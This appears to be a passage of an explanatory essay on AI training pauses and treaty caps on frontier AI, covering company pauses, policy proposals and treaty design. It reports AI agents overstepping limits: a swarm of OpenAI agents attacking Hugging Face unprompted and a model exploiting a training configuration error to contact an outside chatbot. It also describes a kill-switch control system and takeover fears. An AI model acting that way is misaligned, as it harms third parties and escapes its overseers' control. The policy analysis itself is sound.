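| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. In July a swarm of its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and that it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

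In September, one of OpenAI's models exploited a configuration error during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training after tightening its security (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). It had also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), but released a newer version within weeks of the planned date.

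Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the terms of the model, it would no longer hold while a rival built. Even so, it disclosed in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which an AI model practises.

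On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. He wanted better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and better evidence that it would behave as intended. He said that no incident had prompted the delay (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*) and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

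Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. But the company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal trouble.

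The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released new models three weeks earlier, so its products kept selling.

The companies probably had motives besides fear for the public. Better protection of a model's weights also keeps rivals from stealing them, and OpenAI had attacked another company's systems, which could lead to lawsuits. The pauses are good evidence that developers will give up a few weeks of progress when something goes wrong or seems likely to. But each company chose how long to wait, and none gave up the years of growth that a treaty would require them to give up.

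### What the companies and governments asked for

By 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down, because AI was helping to build better AI much faster than before and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved systems might do once they were more powerful. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such systems could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

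That is a frightening number, but OpenAI and Anthropic together already had revenue of more than $100 billion a year. If damage on that scale were the worst that could happen and were unlikely in any one year, it would hardly outweigh the income lost under a lasting cap. The case for such a cap has to rest on larger harms, such as permanent loss of control or human extinction, which are also the hardest to estimate.

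Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical abilities. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments seek agreement with China. He also wanted competition law to exempt cooperation on safety (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*).

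In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would let regulators block the training of models that passed set thresholds of ability without matching safeguards, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait and is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

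In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wishes that Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. The answer would help show how he weighs the danger against the benefits of continuing. Someone who would refuse even that pause thinks the benefits outweigh the danger, but someone who refuses to stop only because China would carry on may think the danger is large enough to justify a cap that included China.

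Hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the limits could rise as safety methods improved (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI's position is like that of a state in the model that would keep to a limit if it could be sure its rival would too.

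But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, say who would check it or set a penalty for breaking it. OpenAI would measure ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Neither company asked for a ceiling on training compute.

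The American and Chinese governments are further from a limit than the companies are, as their recent agreements and planned talks don't limit training. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), they agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Before President Trump's November visit to Shenzhen, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The two countries had also agreed to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

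After the meeting Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. But neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said that the United States opposed any international attempt to "control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good", which suggests he sees far too little danger to support a cap. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

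### Whether time would strain the cap or strengthen it

A cap on AI would probably cost its parties more each year. In the example, states keep to the cap only if the danger is at least 2.5 plus 1.25 times the income each gives up. If that income doubles each year, from 1 to 2 to 4, the danger needed rises from 3.75 to 5 to 7.5. A danger that stayed at 5 would be more than enough in the first year, just enough in the second and too little in the third. Governments that foresaw this would want to leave sooner.

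The income may be growing at least this fast, as Anthropic's revenue did in 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI. The reward for cheating would also grow if companies kept buying chips while the ceiling stayed the same, because a party that broke the agreement could train a much larger model than it could have when the treaty began.

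Opposition to a limit could also become harder to overcome. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists society's growing dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies among the things that could stop governments from restraining AI. Barnett thinks the companies' influence could be reversed, but that dependence would be difficult to undo. Whaling companies similarly came to depend on large catches.

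But the abilities that make AI more profitable may also make it more dangerous. Suppose the danger doubles each year along with the income, from 5 to 10 to 20. It then rises further each year above the 3.75, 5 and 7.5 that restraint requires, so the cap grows stronger. The cap's strength therefore depends on whether the danger keeps pace with the income.

Recent evidence gives some reason to think that fear of advanced AI might hold a limit in place. According to Exame, more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios about the companies' unreleased models, which employees described as more capable and harder to control. Staff were debating whether to keep some models inside the companies or to stop training more advanced ones. The incidents of July and September also made the risk easier to imagine than forecasts had.

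However, companies report income every quarter, while the danger can only be estimated until something goes wrong. A cap that worked would prevent many incidents like those that made governments afraid, so the fear could fade while the lost income kept growing. In a July 2026 survey of treaty endings, Finke warns that a period without incidents under a limit would be weak evidence that development without one was safe.

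Growing danger can help hold a training cap in place only up to a point. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once somebody had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, other states could not be sure that its owner had deleted every copy, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller groups of chips. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, while preserving the option of restraint costs relatively little, because they may not recognise the point after which it is too late. But governments usually feel less fear at that stage, so they would have less reason to want a cap even though it would cost them less.

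### Paying those who lose, or giving them a share

A payment for each year of restraint would give a party one more thing to lose by cheating. In the example, with no danger at all, a yearly payment of 3 would be enough if a party that cheated lost it immediately. But two rivals cannot both gain by paying each other. The money would have to come from countries outside the race that feared its results, or from one rival that wanted the limit much more than the other.

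Compensating for the full loss would take very large sums. Over three decades, the fund that helped poorer countries replace CFCs approved about a sixteenth as much money as Nvidia earned in a single quarter. Governments might cover only part of the loss, for example by paying owners who could no longer use their chips. But these payments would still appear in public budgets, giving a finance ministry that was short of money a reason to oppose the cap.

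Letting the parties keep earning money from AI looks more practical. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use, so companies would lose only the extra income that better models would have brought. This works only if inspectors can tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Barnett warns that states that did not trust such monitoring might, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. Both sides would then lose the income from existing models too. Better monitoring would therefore make the cap cheaper and easier to enforce.

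Finke also considers a joint global project to develop advanced AI while everyone else stays under the ceiling. Members would share what the project produced and lose their share if they left. In the model, a state that held back would then earn something instead of nothing. But Finke thinks the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any one member. If the treaty could not end until a particular state joined the project, that state would also have great influence over how long the limit lasted.

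Members would also have to show each other how they build their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same access employees have, but according to Mowshowitz the evaluators have received less, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The United States and China would be even more reluctant to share this information with each other.

### Five years, with four months' notice

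Finke recommends that a first agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension. A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, and governments may sign more readily if they know when the agreement will end. But companies that expect it to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a race, as Britain must have done before the naval limits expired. Lobbyists would also know exactly when to press their governments.

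Finke would also let a party withdraw before then because of extraordinary events, after four months' notice. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, which has been well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members would need enough time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes twelve months, but one company finished a leading data centre in about four, so Finke chose four. The notice that Argentina and Chile agreed on in 1902 was also about as long as a yard needed to finish a battleship.

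Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which only about 28 per cent had a shorter notice period. He accepts that construction could become faster, which would require even shorter notice. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the right to withdraw. The earlier cases give some support to his concern about outsiders, since Argentina left its limit with Chile because of Brazil, and the United States let New START end partly because of China.

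Between members, construction time may matter less, because each would keep the data centres it already had. By the draft treaty's figures, 100,000 H100 chips would reach the treaty's ceiling in less than three hours and could complete a training run a thousand times larger in about four months. A member that left without notice could therefore have a far stronger model within months, without building another data centre. The notice period would protect the other members only if inspectors stayed in the data centres until it ended.

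Some researchers suggest that the members could jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a rival's training by withholding its own key. Finke assumes that no such system will exist, and that a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation. OpenAI has built something similar for its own use. Before a model in its research systems produces anything, the software must get permission from a central service, and staff can stop a task within 35 seconds, according to The Insider. If the service fails, all requests stop. But OpenAI controls both the service and the models. A treaty would need a service that neither government could switch off or bypass alone, and neither is likely to let its economy depend on one soon.

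### A ceiling that rises on agreed conditions

The parties could also agree in advance on the safety conditions for raising the ceiling. A government that expected to recover some of the lost income later would have less reason to leave now. If the conditions were sound, the ceiling would rise only as the danger fell. Altman wants his limits to work this way, and under Amodei's proposal a model would have to show specific safety properties at each checkpoint before development could continue.

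It is hard to find a condition that measures safety and that rivals can both check. Finke ranks accuracy first and thinks that progress in safety research is the most accurate test, but it is harder to verify than a calendar date. In one trial he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised the computing limit too early.

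Other conditions are easier to check but also easier to manipulate. If the limit could rise only after a period without AI accidents or attacks, someone who wanted to keep it low could cause an incident. Companies would work hard to meet the treaty's conditions, whether or not that made their systems safer. A council of experts could judge the evidence instead, but governments might not accept its view of how much risk was tolerable.

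For this reason Finke would leave the conditions out of the first agreement and have a new organisation propose them over the five years. Governments similarly signed a convention on ozone research in 1985 before they agreed to limit CFCs, but the AI limit would apply from the start. Every party would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. The extension would also need every party's consent, so a party that wanted to race could refuse the conditions and the extension and wait for the limit to run out.
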